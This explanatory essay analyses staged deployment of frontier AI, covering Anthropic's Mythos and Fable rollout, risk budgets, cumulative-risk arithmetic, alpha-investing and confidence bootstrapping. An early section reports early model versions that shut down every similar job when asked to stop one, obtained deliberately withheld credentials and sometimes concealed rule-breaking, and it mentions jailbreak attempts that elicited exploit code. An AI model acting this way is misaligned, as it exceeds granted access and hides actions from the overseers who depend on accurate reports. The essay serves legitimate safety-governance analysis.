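# Staged AI deployment: when evidence from one phase can justify the risk of the next

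## What a staged scheme is and what it promises

Staged deployment means bringing an AI system into use step by step, under limits that the developer loosens as it learns how the system behaves. Developers of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI systems, have adopted it because tests before release miss some dangers that appear only in use, but use also gives a dangerous system the chance to do harm. The developer should learn enough from a first step, kept small so that its risk is tolerable, to make a larger step acceptable.

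One family of models went through such steps in the first half of 2026. On 24 February, staff at the AI company Anthropic began using its large language model Claude Mythos Preview, which was unusually good at finding software flaws and writing code to exploit them. On 7 April the company announced access for roughly 50 outside organisations through a programme called Project Glasswing, and on 2 June it extended the programme to about 150 more. On 9 June it released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class with extra safeguards, to the general public.

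Before giving staff wide access to Mythos Preview, Anthropic checked whether the model would damage the company's own systems, where staff would let it run commands. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model, only a small group had access for 24 hours while specialists ran about a dozen tests in parallel. The tests included replaying a week of real internal coding requests and trying to get the model to steal its own weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). The specialists found no evidence of coherent misaligned goals (stable aims that its developers did not intend) and recommended going ahead.

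The worst behaviour appeared afterwards, in monitored internal use. When a researcher asked an early version to stop one evaluation job, it shut down every similar job running at the company. Other early versions obtained login credentials that Anthropic had deliberately withheld, and in rare cases tried to conceal rule-breaking. Anthropic counted a few dozen significant incidents and acknowledged that it had not known the level of risk when it first let staff use the model. Such behaviour appeared late partly because it is rare. Monitoring found clear cover-ups in fewer than one in a million transcripts from the company's coding tool, and at a rate of one in a million, a test of ten thousand sessions would miss the behaviour 99 times in 100. The testers also struggled to imitate very long working sessions, the kind that worried them most.

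At the partner step, much of the decision came to depend on who would have access to Mythos Preview, rather than on the model itself. The model could find and exploit previously unknown flaws in major operating systems and browsers on its own. Anthropic chose organisations with important software to defend, limited them to defensive work, and required the June group to meet security standards before gaining access.

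General release needed safeguards that would hold against strangers with a motive to break them. Fable 5 relies heavily on classifiers, separate AI systems that detect risky requests and pass them to a weaker model. Anthropic reported that outsiders had spent over 1,000 hours in a bug bounty without finding a universal jailbreak, a technique that unlocks a whole class of harmful behaviour, although the UK's AI Security Institute had made progress towards one in a brief first test. A week earlier, Anthropic had written in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) that neither it nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had yet developed strong enough safeguards. Months of work may have come together in that week, or the earlier text may not have reflected the engineers' latest progress. An outsider cannot tell which, because neither announcement named a test result, fixed beforehand, that would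 count as enough.

### The terms

A *stage* is a period in which people develop or use a system within set limits on capability, users, access or volume. Project Glasswing was a stage limited to a closed list of organisations and one kind of work. A *gate* is the decision, made between two stages, whether to proceed, hold, shrink or withdraw.

The US government soon imposed its own restriction on Fable 5. On 12 June, it barred foreign nationals from using the new models after learning that Amazon researchers had got Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code demonstrating an exploit. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company could not check nationality in real time, so it suspended access for everyone. Fable 5 came back on 1 July with a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases but also flags harmless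 coding requests more often.

The same episode illustrates the *safety margin*, the distance between what a stage permits and the point beyond which nobody knows whether the safeguards are enough. Anthropic uses the phrase more narrowly. It sets its classifiers to block many requests that are probably harmless, so that a user who gets past the classifiers reaches those requests first. Anthropic believes the Amazon technique got into this margin but not beyond it. Anthropic also tested several weaker models, and all of them could produce the same exploit demonstration. This is an argument from *marginal risk*, the risk a system adds to what other available systems already pose. It is a good argument about this bypass, but it gives little assurance about the next one.

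*Exposure* is how much opportunity for harm a stage creates, measured for example in uses, users, permissions or time. It can grow even if no users are added. Anthropic's staff found Mythos Preview so reliable that they often gave it wider permissions and checked on it less than they had with earlier models. The company compares this to mountaineering, where clients hire a skilled guide for harder climbs and may end up in more danger than with a careless novice. Anthropic judged the model to be the best aligned it had released but, for this reason, also probably the one with the greatest alignment-related risk.

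A *risk budget* is the greatest probability of a specified harm that a stage, or the whole programme, may carry. Risk is *bounded* if the probability of that harm over all stages together stays below a ceiling fixed in advance. In a *ratchet*, accepted risk rises from stage to stage and seldom comes back down. Anthropic judged that the risk from misalignment in Mythos Preview was "very low, but higher than for previous models". A series of such verdicts would describe a ratchet, but one alone does not establish it, since the next model's risk might be lower. Without a figure, such a verdict also cannot be compared with a risk budget.

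### Two kinds of step

Some steps expand the use of the same system. When Project Glasswing grew from about 50 organisations to about 200, the new partners were to receive the model that the first group had used for eight weeks, and the first group's experience was directly relevant to what to expect. But new partners such as water and power companies may use the model in ways that the first group did not, and more use gives rare failures more chances to occur.

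Other steps replace the system with a more capable one. The record of safe use then comes from the old system, and someone has to argue that it is still relevant to the new one. That argument relies on *evidence transfer*, the use of results from one system or setting to support a claim about another.

A single announcement can contain both kinds. On 9 June, Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public and its restricted counterpart, Mythos 5, to the Glasswing partners. Anthropic describes the two as configurations of a new model. Some customers had tried Fable 5 early, but the partners' two months of experience concerned an older system, Mythos Preview, even though from outside it looked as if the partners' model had now reached the public. *Anthropic's Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me* (Willison, 2026) quotes Anthropic's statement in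 April that it did not plan to make Mythos Preview generally available.

Anthropic tested the safeguards on a different model. A week after announcing Glasswing, it released Claude Opus 4.7, which has weaker hacking skills, with new cyber safeguards, and said that their performance in real use would help it towards a broad release of Mythos-class models. This order is sensible because a hole in the safeguards does less harm when the model is less capable. But it also limits what the trial can prove, because attackers have less to gain from breaking into a weaker model. A safeguard may have a clean record only because few people seriously tried to break it.

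### How one phase funds the next

The most obvious thing a stage can provide is evidence. The *prior doubt* is the probability, before the stage begins, that the system has a flaw that could cause the harm. Uneventful use under good monitoring lowers this doubt and an incident raises it, but an incident can also show the developer what to repair. For example, Anthropic changed how it trained Mythos Preview at several points after seeing reckless behaviour in early versions, and it saw no equally severe cases in the final version.

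A stage can also provide time, and sometimes money, for safeguards. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) defines staged release as including intervals for investments that reduce risk, such as monitoring for malicious users and research on possible harms. In the month before Fable 5 came out, Anthropic moved staff from other teams to double the number working on its cyber safeguards. Outsiders can use the time too. By June the Glasswing partners had found more than 10,000 serious security flaws, and each repair leaves one fewer for an attacker with a similar model to exploit. Anthropic noted, however, that verifying, disclosing and patching had become the bottleneck, so the delay provided less protection than the number of discoveries suggests. Revenue from a stage could also pay for safeguards, if a rule or the developer's own judgement directs it there.

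The remaining sense of funding is literal. A developer can deposit money before a stage begins, and whatever is not spent on compensating for harm by the end can back the next stage. The deposit pays for damage and gives the developer a reason to be careful, but it does not directly make an accident less likely. Neither a large deposit nor a long wait without testing is evidence that a system is safe.

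### Three families of proposal

A *responsible scaling policy* is a developer's published set of rules requiring stronger safeguards for more capable models. It defines *capability thresholds*, the levels of ability that call for those safeguards. One threshold in Anthropic's policy concerns models that could significantly help people with basic technical training make known chemical or biological weapons. Anthropic responded to this threshold for Mythos Preview with real-time classifiers and access controls. These policies mainly govern the move to a more capable system. They are largely commitments that developers set for themselves, and they do not cover every important gate. For example, Anthropic says its decision not to release Mythos Preview to the public did not stem from its policy's requirements.

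In *phased rollouts*, the developer controls exposure by deciding who may use a system, through what channel and how much, and widens access as experience accumulates. Whether a step can be undone matters a great deal. A company that runs a model on its own computers can withdraw it within hours, as Anthropic did in June. Nobody can recall published weights that thousands of people have downloaded, though the developer can still withhold the next stage.

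Under *escrowed liability*, a developer deposits money with a third party before a stage begins. The third party pays the money out if harm occurs and returns it as the developer shows that the system is safe. The scheme resembles bonds and insurance. Its advantage is that a developer with private doubts about a system would face a cost at the start of the stage, before anyone is harmed, while a confident developer would expect its money back. The scheme does not adequately cover harms that are much larger than the deposit or so severe that compensation means little. It is the least developed of the three families for frontier AI.

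### From GPT-2 to restricted access

The best-known early case in AI is GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI built in four sizes and released over nine months in 2019, from the smallest and least capable to the largest and most capable. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (OpenAI, 2019) explains that larger versions tended to write more coherent text and so to be more open to misuse, and that staggering the releases left time to analyse risks and use findings from smaller versions to guide decisions about larger ones. Meanwhile, OpenAI worked with outside partners and studied how to detect machine-written text. In August, after releasing the 774-million-parameter version, OpenAI said that misuse of it, or a partner's findings, could still change the plan for the largest version.

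Nothing did, and in November OpenAI published the 1.5-billion-parameter version with its weights. Other groups had released larger models since August, but OpenAI said it had kept to its schedule to give the field a test case of a complete staged release. The release was a useful test of procedure, but it could not show whether the gates would have stopped a dangerous model, because GPT-2 was not dangerous. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Claude Mythos*, calls the model harmless in hindsight but defends the original worry as reasonable.

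The staged release of Stable Diffusion, Stability AI's image generator, was less orderly. In 2022, the company first offered the model as a hosted service and planned to publish the weights later. According to *The Gradient of Generative AI Release*, the weights leaked 12 days after the hosted release, so the second stage began without the company deciding to start it.

In September 2023 Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, and OpenAI followed in December with its Preparedness Framework. These documents set out how each company would treat models it had not yet trained, whereas the staged plan for GPT-2 had covered only that model.

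By 2026 developers were again withholding their strongest models from the public, and this time they could cite specific dangers. Willison, a software developer who writes about language models, remarked that calling a model too dangerous to release is a great way to build buzz, but still judged the caution over Mythos Preview warranted, partly because maintainers of widely used software had begun to receive good AI-made vulnerability reports. Governments also began to influence who got access. In late June OpenAI limited its new model GPT-5.6 Sol to customers approved by the Trump administration, at the administration's request. *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (O'Brien, 2026) reports that OpenAI expected wider availability within weeks and did not want such a process to become the long-term default.

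Restricted access to the Mythos family began as a stage before general release, but it has continued since that release as a standing arrangement. In November 2026, Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* listed that model as available only to vetted organisations, while the public used Fable 5.2, the same underlying model with safeguards.

### Sound steps, unsound series

A developer at a gate usually compares the next stage with the last one. If the last stage went tolerably and the next is only a little larger or more capable, the step looks reasonable, and it may well be. But this comparison leaves out the starting point, so risk can rise a long way through small increases that each look acceptable. Even if the risk per stage stays constant, the total risk grows with each stage. Over ten stages, an independent 1% chance of disaster at each adds up to a nearly 10% chance of at least one.

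The evidence can become weaker at the same time. Mythos Preview reached the top of many of Anthropic's most objective tests, so the company relied more on trends and its staff's impressions. Anthropic concluded that catastrophic risks remained low, but said it would probably have to raise its standards significantly to keep them low. It also publishes periodic risk reports that cover all its current models rather than a single release, but each report gives the level of risk at only one date. To judge whether the whole series of stages is acceptable, someone must set a limit on total risk before the first stage and track how much of it each stage uses.

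## How the risks of successive stages add up

Tracking a limit on total risk takes a rule for combining the risks of single stages. Let r₁ be the chance that the first stage causes the specified harm, r₂ the chance that the second does so if the first has passed safely, and so on. Each rᵢ assumes that every earlier stage went well. A programme comes through n stages unharmed only if it comes through each in turn, so the chances of safe passage multiply, and the chance of harm is the remainder:

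chance of harm over n stages = 1 − (1 − r₁)(1 − r₂) … (1 − rₙ)

The stages need not be independent, because each rᵢ is calculated given what happened in earlier stages. Suppose a model has a 1% chance of a hidden flaw that would certainly cause the harm during the first stage. The first stage then carries a 1% risk, and later stages with the same model add none from this flaw, so the total stays at 1%. If each of ten stages used a new model with its own 1% chance of such a flaw, the total would be nearly 10%, as in the independent case. Real cases lie between these two, because safe use usually reduces doubt about a system without removing it.

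When the risks are small, adding them gives almost the same total as multiplying the chances of getting through each stage without harm, and any error overstates the risk. Before the first stage begins, stage five adds at most r₅ to the total, because the programme may not get that far. A developer that keeps the sum of its stage risks below 2% therefore keeps the overall chance of harm below 2%.

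### A series with no last stage

A developer may expect to keep training new models for as long as it is in business. If every rᵢ is below 1 and the sum r₁ + r₂ + r₃ + … is finite, there is some chance that the harm never happens. If the sum grows without limit, the harm will eventually happen with probability 1.

The chance of safely passing a stage with risk r is 1 − r, which is never larger than e^(−r). The chance of passing n stages safely is therefore at most e raised to minus the sum of their risks. If the sum grows without limit, that chance shrinks to zero. If the sum is finite, the risks from some stage onwards add up to less than one half, so the chance of passing all of those stages safely is more than one half. Only finitely many stages come before that point, and each can be passed safely, so the chance of passing all of them is above zero. The chance of passing every stage is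 the product of these two chances, so it is also above zero.

The same arithmetic covers risk that builds up continuously while a system is in use. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) uses a hazard rate, which is the chance per month of a catastrophe at a given time if none has happened yet. Adding up the hazard over a period gives the cumulative hazard H, and the probability of a catastrophe in that period is 1 − e^(−H). A constant hazard of 1% a month gives a probability of about 11% over a year.

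Requiring the risks of all stages to have a finite sum is a weak requirement. A programme that takes a 90% risk at its first stage and none afterwards meets it, yet has only a 10% chance of passing safely. To keep total risk within a 2% ceiling, the developer has to keep the product of the stages' probabilities of safe passage at 98% or more, which limits the risk at early stages as well as later ones.

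### Three schedules

Suppose three developers each accept a 1% risk at the first stage. The first accepts 1% at every later stage too. The second divides 1% by the stage number, accepting 0.5% at stage 2, 0.33% at stage 3 and 0.1% at stage 10. The third halves its risk at each new stage. The table gives the chance that each developer has caused the harm by a given point.

| Risk accepted | After 10 stages | After 69 stages | After 1,000 stages | For ever |
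|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% at every stage | 9.6% | 50% | over 99.9% | certain |
| 1% divided by the stage number | 2.9% | 4.7% | 7.2% | certain |
| 1%, then half the previous risk | just under 2% | just under 2% | just under 2% | just under 2% |

The middle schedule is the misleading one because its risk falls at every stage. A developer following it could truthfully say each time that the next stage will be safer than the last. Yet the sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … grows without limit, so harm is eventually certain. The cumulative risk would reach 50% only after about 10³⁰ stages, but it would exceed a 2% ceiling at the fourth. For any programme that people will actually run, the size of the sum over the stages they can foresee matters more than whether it converges.

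Halving the permitted risk at each stage is also stricter than necessary. Dividing 1% by the square of the stage number keeps the total below 1.7% however many stages there are, and it permits a risk of 0.01% at the tenth stage, five times what halving permits there. If a programme will end after ten stages, a flat 0.2% per stage keeps the total under 2%. The developer must then stop after the tenth stage or keep the eleventh stage's risk within what remains of the 2%.

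### What the schedules require of safety work

Keeping the risk constant may require little new work if the same system stays in use under the same conditions. If each stage brings a more capable model, the safeguards have to improve to keep the risk from rising. Suppose the danger before safeguards doubles from one stage to the next. Under a constant schedule, the safeguards at the tenth stage must reduce the risk by a factor 512 times as large as at the first. A schedule that divides the allowed risk by the stage number raises that figure to 5,120, and one that halves the allowed risk at each stage raises it to about 262,000. The doubling is an assumption, but the gap between the schedules is large at any plausible rate of growth.

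Gan's scenario illustrates how hard it could be to keep within even a constant limit on risk. The limit there is close to a 1% chance of catastrophe per month, and the danger from the final model, without added protection, is about 57 times as high. Safety research therefore has to halve the danger nearly six times. If a company devotes all its computing power to this research, each halving takes 2.9 months, and the whole reduction takes at least 17.2 months. One policy that keeps within the limit and delays development by no more than a year leaves an 8% chance of catastrophe overall, against 75% at full speed. Under that policy, customers lose 13% of the value of the services they would have received over five years. The scenario's inputs come from a forecasting group's judgments, and Gan notes that nobody has measured how much a month of safety research reduces the danger.

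People who favour slowing down disagree about this quantity. Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group, reads Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei as believing that a slowdown within one country could make the risks "very small". Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, replies that this would take many years of slowdown, far longer than the US lead over China, and so would probably require an international agreement. If Lifland is right, a developer on a steeply falling schedule would spend most of its time waiting at gates.

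Waiting also carries risk. Gan separates *state hazard*, which builds up for as long as a model of a given capability is in the world, from *step hazard*, which comes from advancing to a stronger one. A pause stops step hazard but lets state hazard continue, so the total should include the risk of holding at a gate. In Gan's model, step hazard depends on how far capability advances, so dividing one large advance into ten small ones does not reduce it. Smaller steps help if the developer learns something between them and acts on it.

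### The same shapes in models of economic growth

Economists have asked a similar question about technology as a whole. In *Existential Risk and Growth*, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024) model a civilisation in which new technology raises both wealth and the hazard of extinction or a comparable disaster. They reach the continuous form of the condition above, that long-run survival is possible only if the hazard summed over all future time is finite. Stopping technological progress does not avoid the risk if a dangerous technology already exists, because a constant hazard will eventually cause a catastrophe.

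In their main model, a planner decides at each moment how much consumption to give up for safety. The outcome depends on γ (gamma), which measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people get richer. If γ is below 1, people keep wanting more consumption so strongly that the hazard settles at a constant level above zero. If γ equals 1, the hazard falls in proportion to 1/time, and if γ is above 1, it eventually falls exponentially. These are continuous versions of the three schedules, and only the last gives civilisation any chance of surviving indefinitely.

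Trammell and Aschenbrenner take 1.5 as a central estimate of γ. In their illustrative run, the hazard is about 0.1% a year today and rises for roughly 25 years before falling. The summed hazard is finite and the path is optimal by the planner's own preferences, but the total chance of catastrophe is still about 35%, so someone holding to a 2% ceiling would have to reject it.

The result assumes that a richer society can lower the hazard without giving up the consumption it already has. If that never becomes possible, survival in the model requires consumption to fall to zero. In a later version, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) find that the growth rate with the least total risk is typically positive and may be high, because growth brings safer technology and more willingness to pay for it sooner. But the policy conclusion applies poorly to AI companies. The earlier paper warns that this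 kind of argument covers speeding up all technology in balance, and that accelerating one dangerous technology ahead of its defences can increase the risk. It also discusses a "Russian roulette" model by the economist Charles Jones, in which each new development carries its own risk however fast it arrives. A series of new AI models seems closer to this case, where speed alone doesn't change the total risk, which falls only if someone makes individual developments safer or forgoes some of them.

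### Spending an allowance or earning one

Statisticians face a similar problem when they run many tests in a row, because each test has some chance of a false positive and these chances accumulate. Their methods can be applied to a gate if its test starts from the hypothesis that the next stage is unsafe and approves the stage only when the evidence is strong enough to reject that hypothesis. The symbol αⱼ (alpha) denotes the chance that the test at gate j approves the next stage if that stage is unsafe.

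*Alpha-spending*, a method from sequential clinical trials, fixes a total allowance α in advance and divides it among the tests so that α₁ + α₂ + … never exceeds α. The chance of ever making a wrong approval then stays at or below α, whatever the results along the way. The halving schedule, for example, starts with an allowance of 2% and gives each gate half of what remains.

The drawback is that later tests become very strict. At the tenth gate the halving schedule leaves an error chance of about 0.002%, and a perfectly sound system may fail simply because nobody can collect enough evidence to meet that standard. Foster and Stine (2008), in *α‐investing*, proposed a rule under which the allowance can grow. The tester starts with some "wealth", W(0), and chooses αⱼ before each test. The result then changes the wealth as follows:

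if the test rejects the hypothesis (an approval): W(j) = W(j−1) + ω

if it does not: W(j) = W(j−1) − αⱼ / (1 − αⱼ)

Here ω (omega) is a fixed reward. In the simplest version, the reward and the starting wealth both equal α, and the tester may never choose an αⱼ that could push the wealth below zero. A test that leads to an approval adds ω to the wealth, and any other test reduces it. This suits a scientist screening thousands of genes, because a run of discoveries is a reason to keep looking.

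The rule limits the expected number of wrong approvals divided by the expected number of all approvals, so it permits more errors as approvals accumulate. (The exact version adds a small constant to the bottom of the fraction.) Suppose α = 5% and the first nine stages are all sound and all pass. The wealth has grown from 0.05 to 0.50, and the tester may set α₁₀ at one third, because a failed test at that level would reduce the wealth by exactly 0.50. If the tenth stage is unsafe, it has a one in three chance of approval. The expected number of wrong approvals is then 0.33 out of 9.33, or 3.6%, which is within the 5% limit even though the chance of having made a wrong approval is 33%.

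Later work has tightened the method without changing this feature. *Online Rules for Control of False Discovery Rate and False Discovery Exceedance* (2016) points out that a ratio of two expected numbers can differ greatly from the expected proportion of errors, which is usually what people want to limit. *SAFFRON* (2018) derives a modified alpha-investing rule that controls the expected proportion if the tests are independent. A proportion is still the wrong thing to control when a single error could be irreversible. A false lead in genetics wastes some laboratory time, and the true discoveries keep their value. If an approved AI system causes a permanent catastrophe, the nine sound approvals before it do not offset the loss.

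After several safe releases, a developer may naturally feel that it has earned some slack, even if it has never heard of alpha-investing. This is partly legitimate, because a good record may show that the next stage is less risky than the developer thought, and a lower r uses up less of the allowance. Unused allowance can also carry over if a stage turns out to have been safer than its budget assumed. But a good record does not make a larger total risk acceptable, and getting through a stage safely does not restore the allowance used on it. When forecasting what will happen next, a developer about to start the sixth stage can rightly ignore the risks of the first five, because they are over. But if it therefore starts each stage with a full allowance, it has returned to the constant schedule, and the ceiling agreed at the beginning no longer limits the total risk.

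Even alpha-spending gives a firm bound only if the stated error rates are right. α is normally a cautious estimate of r, because a wrong approval does not always lead to harm. But a stage that passes as "safe enough" may still carry some risk, which must also count against the budget. In a clinical trial, random assignment of patients gives researchers good grounds for their error rate. A test of an AI system has no comparable guarantee if the system behaves differently in use, and the true chance of a wrong approval may then be far higher than the plan states.

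### Where the ceiling comes from

The ceiling has to be chosen separately from this arithmetic. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) is the fullest early treatment of how to choose one for AI. It defines a *risk threshold* as a limit on the estimated likelihood and severity of harm, rather than on a model's capabilities. Other industries have such limits. US aviation rules allow a failure that would prevent safe flight and landing at most once in a billion flight-hours. British nuclear regulators treat a plant's yearly risk of killing a member of the public as unacceptable above one in 10,000 and broadly acceptable below one in a million.

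Koessler and colleagues found that regulators mainly arrive at these numbers by copying other industries, weighing costs against benefits, or looking at the risks people already accept in activities such as driving. Copying seems to be the most common method. For accidents that kill 1,000 people, accepted frequencies range from one in a million to one in 100 billion per year.

Most of these limits apply per flight-hour or per plant-year, so they don't limit the chance of ever having an accident. That is acceptable in aviation because the industry can survive a crash and learn from it. For a harm that can happen only once, someone has to convert the rate into a total. US rocket-launch rules are a simple example of setting a total. They used to allow a risk of 30 in a million for each of three hazards (debris, toxic release and blast) and now set one limit of 100 in a million for all three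 combined. Launch operators can divide that total as they like, but listing a fourth hazard would not increase it.

The most concrete proposal for AI still sets a rate of risk. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* describes a maximum risk threshold, enforced by independent assessors, as its best guess at the ideal regime, but says it needs more preparation. Its example, as Gan reports it, is a 1% existential risk per company per month. A company that stayed at that limit for a year would create a risk of about 11%. Three such companies would create a risk of about 30% if their hazards added up. In the project's worked example, according to *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), capping risk lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75% to about 40%. That would be a great improvement on the project's own forecast, but hardly anyone would choose 40% as a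 ceiling.

Others want a far stricter limit. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk, quotes the computer scientist Stuart Russell asking companies to prove that their annual risk of losing control is below one in 100 million, in line with requirements for nuclear reactors. If the risk stayed at that level, it would take a million years to add up to 1%. No developer is close to being able to demonstrate a risk that low.

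Company policies mostly do not address the question. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) notes that their thresholds use phrases such as "meaningful uplift" without the numbers needed to enforce them consistently. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave one framework 0% for quantitative risk tolerance because the framework referred only to capabilities that could cause "severe public safety risks". Such wording may describe a serious danger accurately, but without a number, a developer cannot subtract the risk of one stage from a total risk budget.

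The vagueness is understandable because these risks are hard to estimate, which Koessler and colleagues themselves call the key argument against risk thresholds. Past incidents provide little data, nobody understands well why AI systems fail, and the worst outcomes may come about in ways no one has thought of. A numerical limit also gives companies an incentive to produce low estimates. Koessler and colleagues therefore propose that risk thresholds inform decisions without determining them. A regulator or company would first set an acceptable level of risk, then work out which capabilities and safeguards would probably keep within it. It would mainly use the resulting capability thresholds, which are easier to measure, to decide whether to move to the next stage. To make estimates harder to manipulate, they suggest using outside assessors and splitting a risk into parts that different people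 judge separately. They add that companies already accept some level of risk whenever they release a model, whether or not they write it down.

More recent work has tried to make the translation. In *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026) estimate the yearly harm from misuse by multiplying the number of attempts by the chance that an attempt succeeds and the harm from each success. They subtract the harm that would occur without AI, then scale the result by how widely the developer releases the model, so the same model can be within the limit at one stage and over it at the next. But they judged the evidence on biological risk too limited to support any numerical floor, so the objection still holds in one of the areas where a ceiling matters most. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) favours Bayesian networks, which break an uncertain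 outcome into linked events and attach a probability to each link. This makes it easier to see which assumption most affects the result, though the probability for each link must still be defensible.

Expert opinion can fill some gaps, but the estimates are high. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a panel of 272 experts put 18 of 24 AI risks above a 10% probability of catastrophe (for example, more than a million deaths or $100 billion in losses) between 2025 and 2030. If those 18 risks were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be over 85%. That figure should not be read as a forecast, because the risks surely overlap, and $100 billion in losses is far less than extinction. Still, the estimates suggest that a 2% ceiling on this broad class of harm would already be impossible to meet, and that a usable risk budget has to define the harm narrowly.

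Opinions also differ on who should set the threshold. Koessler and colleagues consider regulators the most legitimate choice, whereas most of the 166 experts surveyed in *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (2025) thought that neither companies nor governments should set thresholds alone. Either arrangement seems better than leaving the decision to the company that wants to move to the next stage.

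Publishing a rough risk estimate before each stage partly answers the estimation problem, because it lets outsiders add up the risk a developer has accepted so far. But errors in the estimates carry over into the total. If every estimate in the halving schedule were five times too low, the true risk would be nearly 10% instead of 2%. The same method would probably produce all the estimates, so later stages would repeat the error rather than average it out. A developer with estimates this unreliable would have to aim well below its risk ceiling to have much confidence of staying under it.

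## How safe operation earns further operation

A developer can rely less on doubtful risk estimates if a system's own record counts as evidence for moving to the next stage. Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2022), in *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety based on past safe operation*, calculated how much further use a safe record can justify. In the process they call *confidence bootstrapping*, some initial confidence justifies a little operation, and safe operation then adds confidence, which justifies more operation. They developed the method for self-driving vehicles, but the mathematics applies to any system that people use many times under similar conditions.

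The method has two main inputs, P and T. P is the probability, before operation begins, that the system has no flaw that could cause the mishap in question, so the prior doubt is 1 − P. T is the amount of operation so far without such a mishap, counted in trips, miles or uses. The assessor also chooses the confidence required, say 95%, that the next period will pass without a mishap. The method then gives the *confidence horizon*, the amount of further operation for which the record supports that confidence, expressed as a multiple of the record, kT. If P is 0.92 and the required confidence is 95%, k is about 5, so 1,000 safe trips justify about 5,000 more.

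### Reasoning from the worst case

The calculation treats every trip as an independent trial with the same unknown chance q of a mishap. With probability P, the system has no flaw and q is zero. Otherwise q is above zero by an unknown amount. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising probabilities given new evidence, can combine these beliefs with the record of T safe trips. In its usual form, however, it requires a probability for every possible value of q, such as one mishap in ten trips or one in a million.

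Hardly anyone could justify such a list. Strigini and Povyakalo (2013), in *Software fault-freeness and reliability predictions*, point out that experts judge probabilities well mainly when they make many predictions and soon learn the results, as weather forecasters do. A specialist in safety-critical software has direct experience of few products and often has too little information to know how reliable the good ones were.

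*Conservative Bayesian inference* is a way around this problem. The assessor states only what the evidence supports, here the value of P. The calculation then uses the beliefs about q that are consistent with P and give the highest estimate of the risk. If P and the other assumptions are right, no other beliefs about q could justify a higher estimate.

The worst case is a flaw rare enough to have caused no mishaps in the first T trips but common enough to cause one in the next kT. A more common flaw would probably have caused a mishap already, and a much rarer one probably won't cause any in the next kT. Strigini and Povyakalo proved that the worst case puts all of the doubt on a single value of q. Spreading the doubt across common and rare flaws would improve the outlook, because a safe record would make the rare ones more likely.

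Let x = (1 − q)^T, the chance that a system with this flaw would have come through the first T trips safely. Its chance of also coming through the next kT is x^k. By Bayes' rule, the probability that the system is flawed, given the safe record, is (1 − P)x / (P + (1 − P)x). Multiplying this by the chance that the flaw then causes a mishap, 1 − x^k, gives the risk for one value of x, and the worst case is the largest such risk:

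worst-case chance of a mishap = maximum, over x between 0 and 1, of (1 − P)x(1 − x^k) / (P + (1 − P)x)

T no longer appears because, for a record of any length, each x between 0 and 1 corresponds to some value of q. Only k, the ratio of future to past operation, matters.

With P = 0.9 and k = 5, the risk is highest at x ≈ 0.69, where a flawed system would have had a 69% chance of a clean record. Given that record, the probability that the system is flawed is 7.1%, and the flaw would have an 84% chance of causing a mishap during the next 5T. Multiplying the two gives a 6% risk of a mishap, which matches the 94% confidence that Bishop and colleagues report. Raising P to 0.92 lowers the risk to 4.8%, which meets the 95% standard. If the record is 1,000 trips long, the worst flaw would cause a mishap about once in 2,700 trips.

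Assumptions that look cautious can be much less safe than this. Suppose the assessor assumes that, if there is a flaw, every value of q between 0 and 1 is equally likely. Flawed systems would then fail on half their trips on average. But 1,000 safe trips rule out nearly all of these flawed systems, so the calculated risk over the next 5,000 trips is about 0.01% instead of 6%. Strigini and Povyakalo call this kind of initial pessimism deceptive.

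The table gives the values of P that Bishop and colleagues calculated for different lengths of the next stage.

| Next stage as a multiple of the record (k) | P needed for 90% confidence | P needed for 95% confidence | P needed for 99% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.26 | 0.50 | 0.86 |
| 1 | 0.67 | 0.82 | 0.96 |
| 5 | 0.84 | 0.92 | 0.98 |
| 10 | 0.86 | 0.93 | 0.99 |
| 100 | 0.89 | 0.95 | 0.99 |

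A short next stage needs much less prior confidence than a long one. If the next stage is 100 times as long as the record (k = 100), the required prior confidence P is almost as high as the confidence it has to support, so the record adds almost nothing. When the prior doubt is small, the worst-case risk of the next stage is about 7% of that doubt if the stage is a fifth as long as the record, 25% if equally long and 58% if five times as long. A developer that wants the risk to be far below the prior doubt must therefore keep the stage short compared with the record.

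### Growth shortens the horizon

The confidence horizon is an amount of operation, and a growing fleet uses it up faster. If k is 5 and the fleet stays the same size, one safe year supports five more. If a factory adds vehicles at a constant rate, and every vehicle runs equally often, total operation grows with the square of time. After an elapsed time t, the horizon in calendar time, h, follows from

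(t + h)² = (k + 1)t², so h = (√(k + 1) − 1)t

With k = 5, h is 1.45t, so one safe year supports only about 17 more months. This result does not depend on how fast the factory produces vehicles, as long as the rate is constant.

The same reasoning gives a less favorable result for exponential growth, because the horizon never lengthens. With k = 5, the horizon ends when total operation reaches six times the record. If total operation doubles every year, this takes about 2.6 years, however long the record already is. If the use of an AI product doubled every three months, the horizon would stay at about eight months.

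Bishop and colleagues simulated a fleet built for restricted sites such as mines. Five vehicles complete a 24-month pilot without a mishap. With k = 5, that record would support another ten years of operation for the same five vehicles. When series production then adds ten vehicles a month, the horizon drops to 10 months. If production instead starts at three vehicles a month and rises to ten after a year, the horizon never falls below 15.4 months. The slower start means 84 fewer vehicles in the first year of production and gives decision-makers about five more months to notice a problem or change course.

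The vehicles are the same before and after the drop, and only the exposure has changed. The horizon should also account for planned growth, so a developer that expects its user numbers to jump next month cannot use this month's numbers to work out how long its record will last.

### Prior doubt limits lifetime risk

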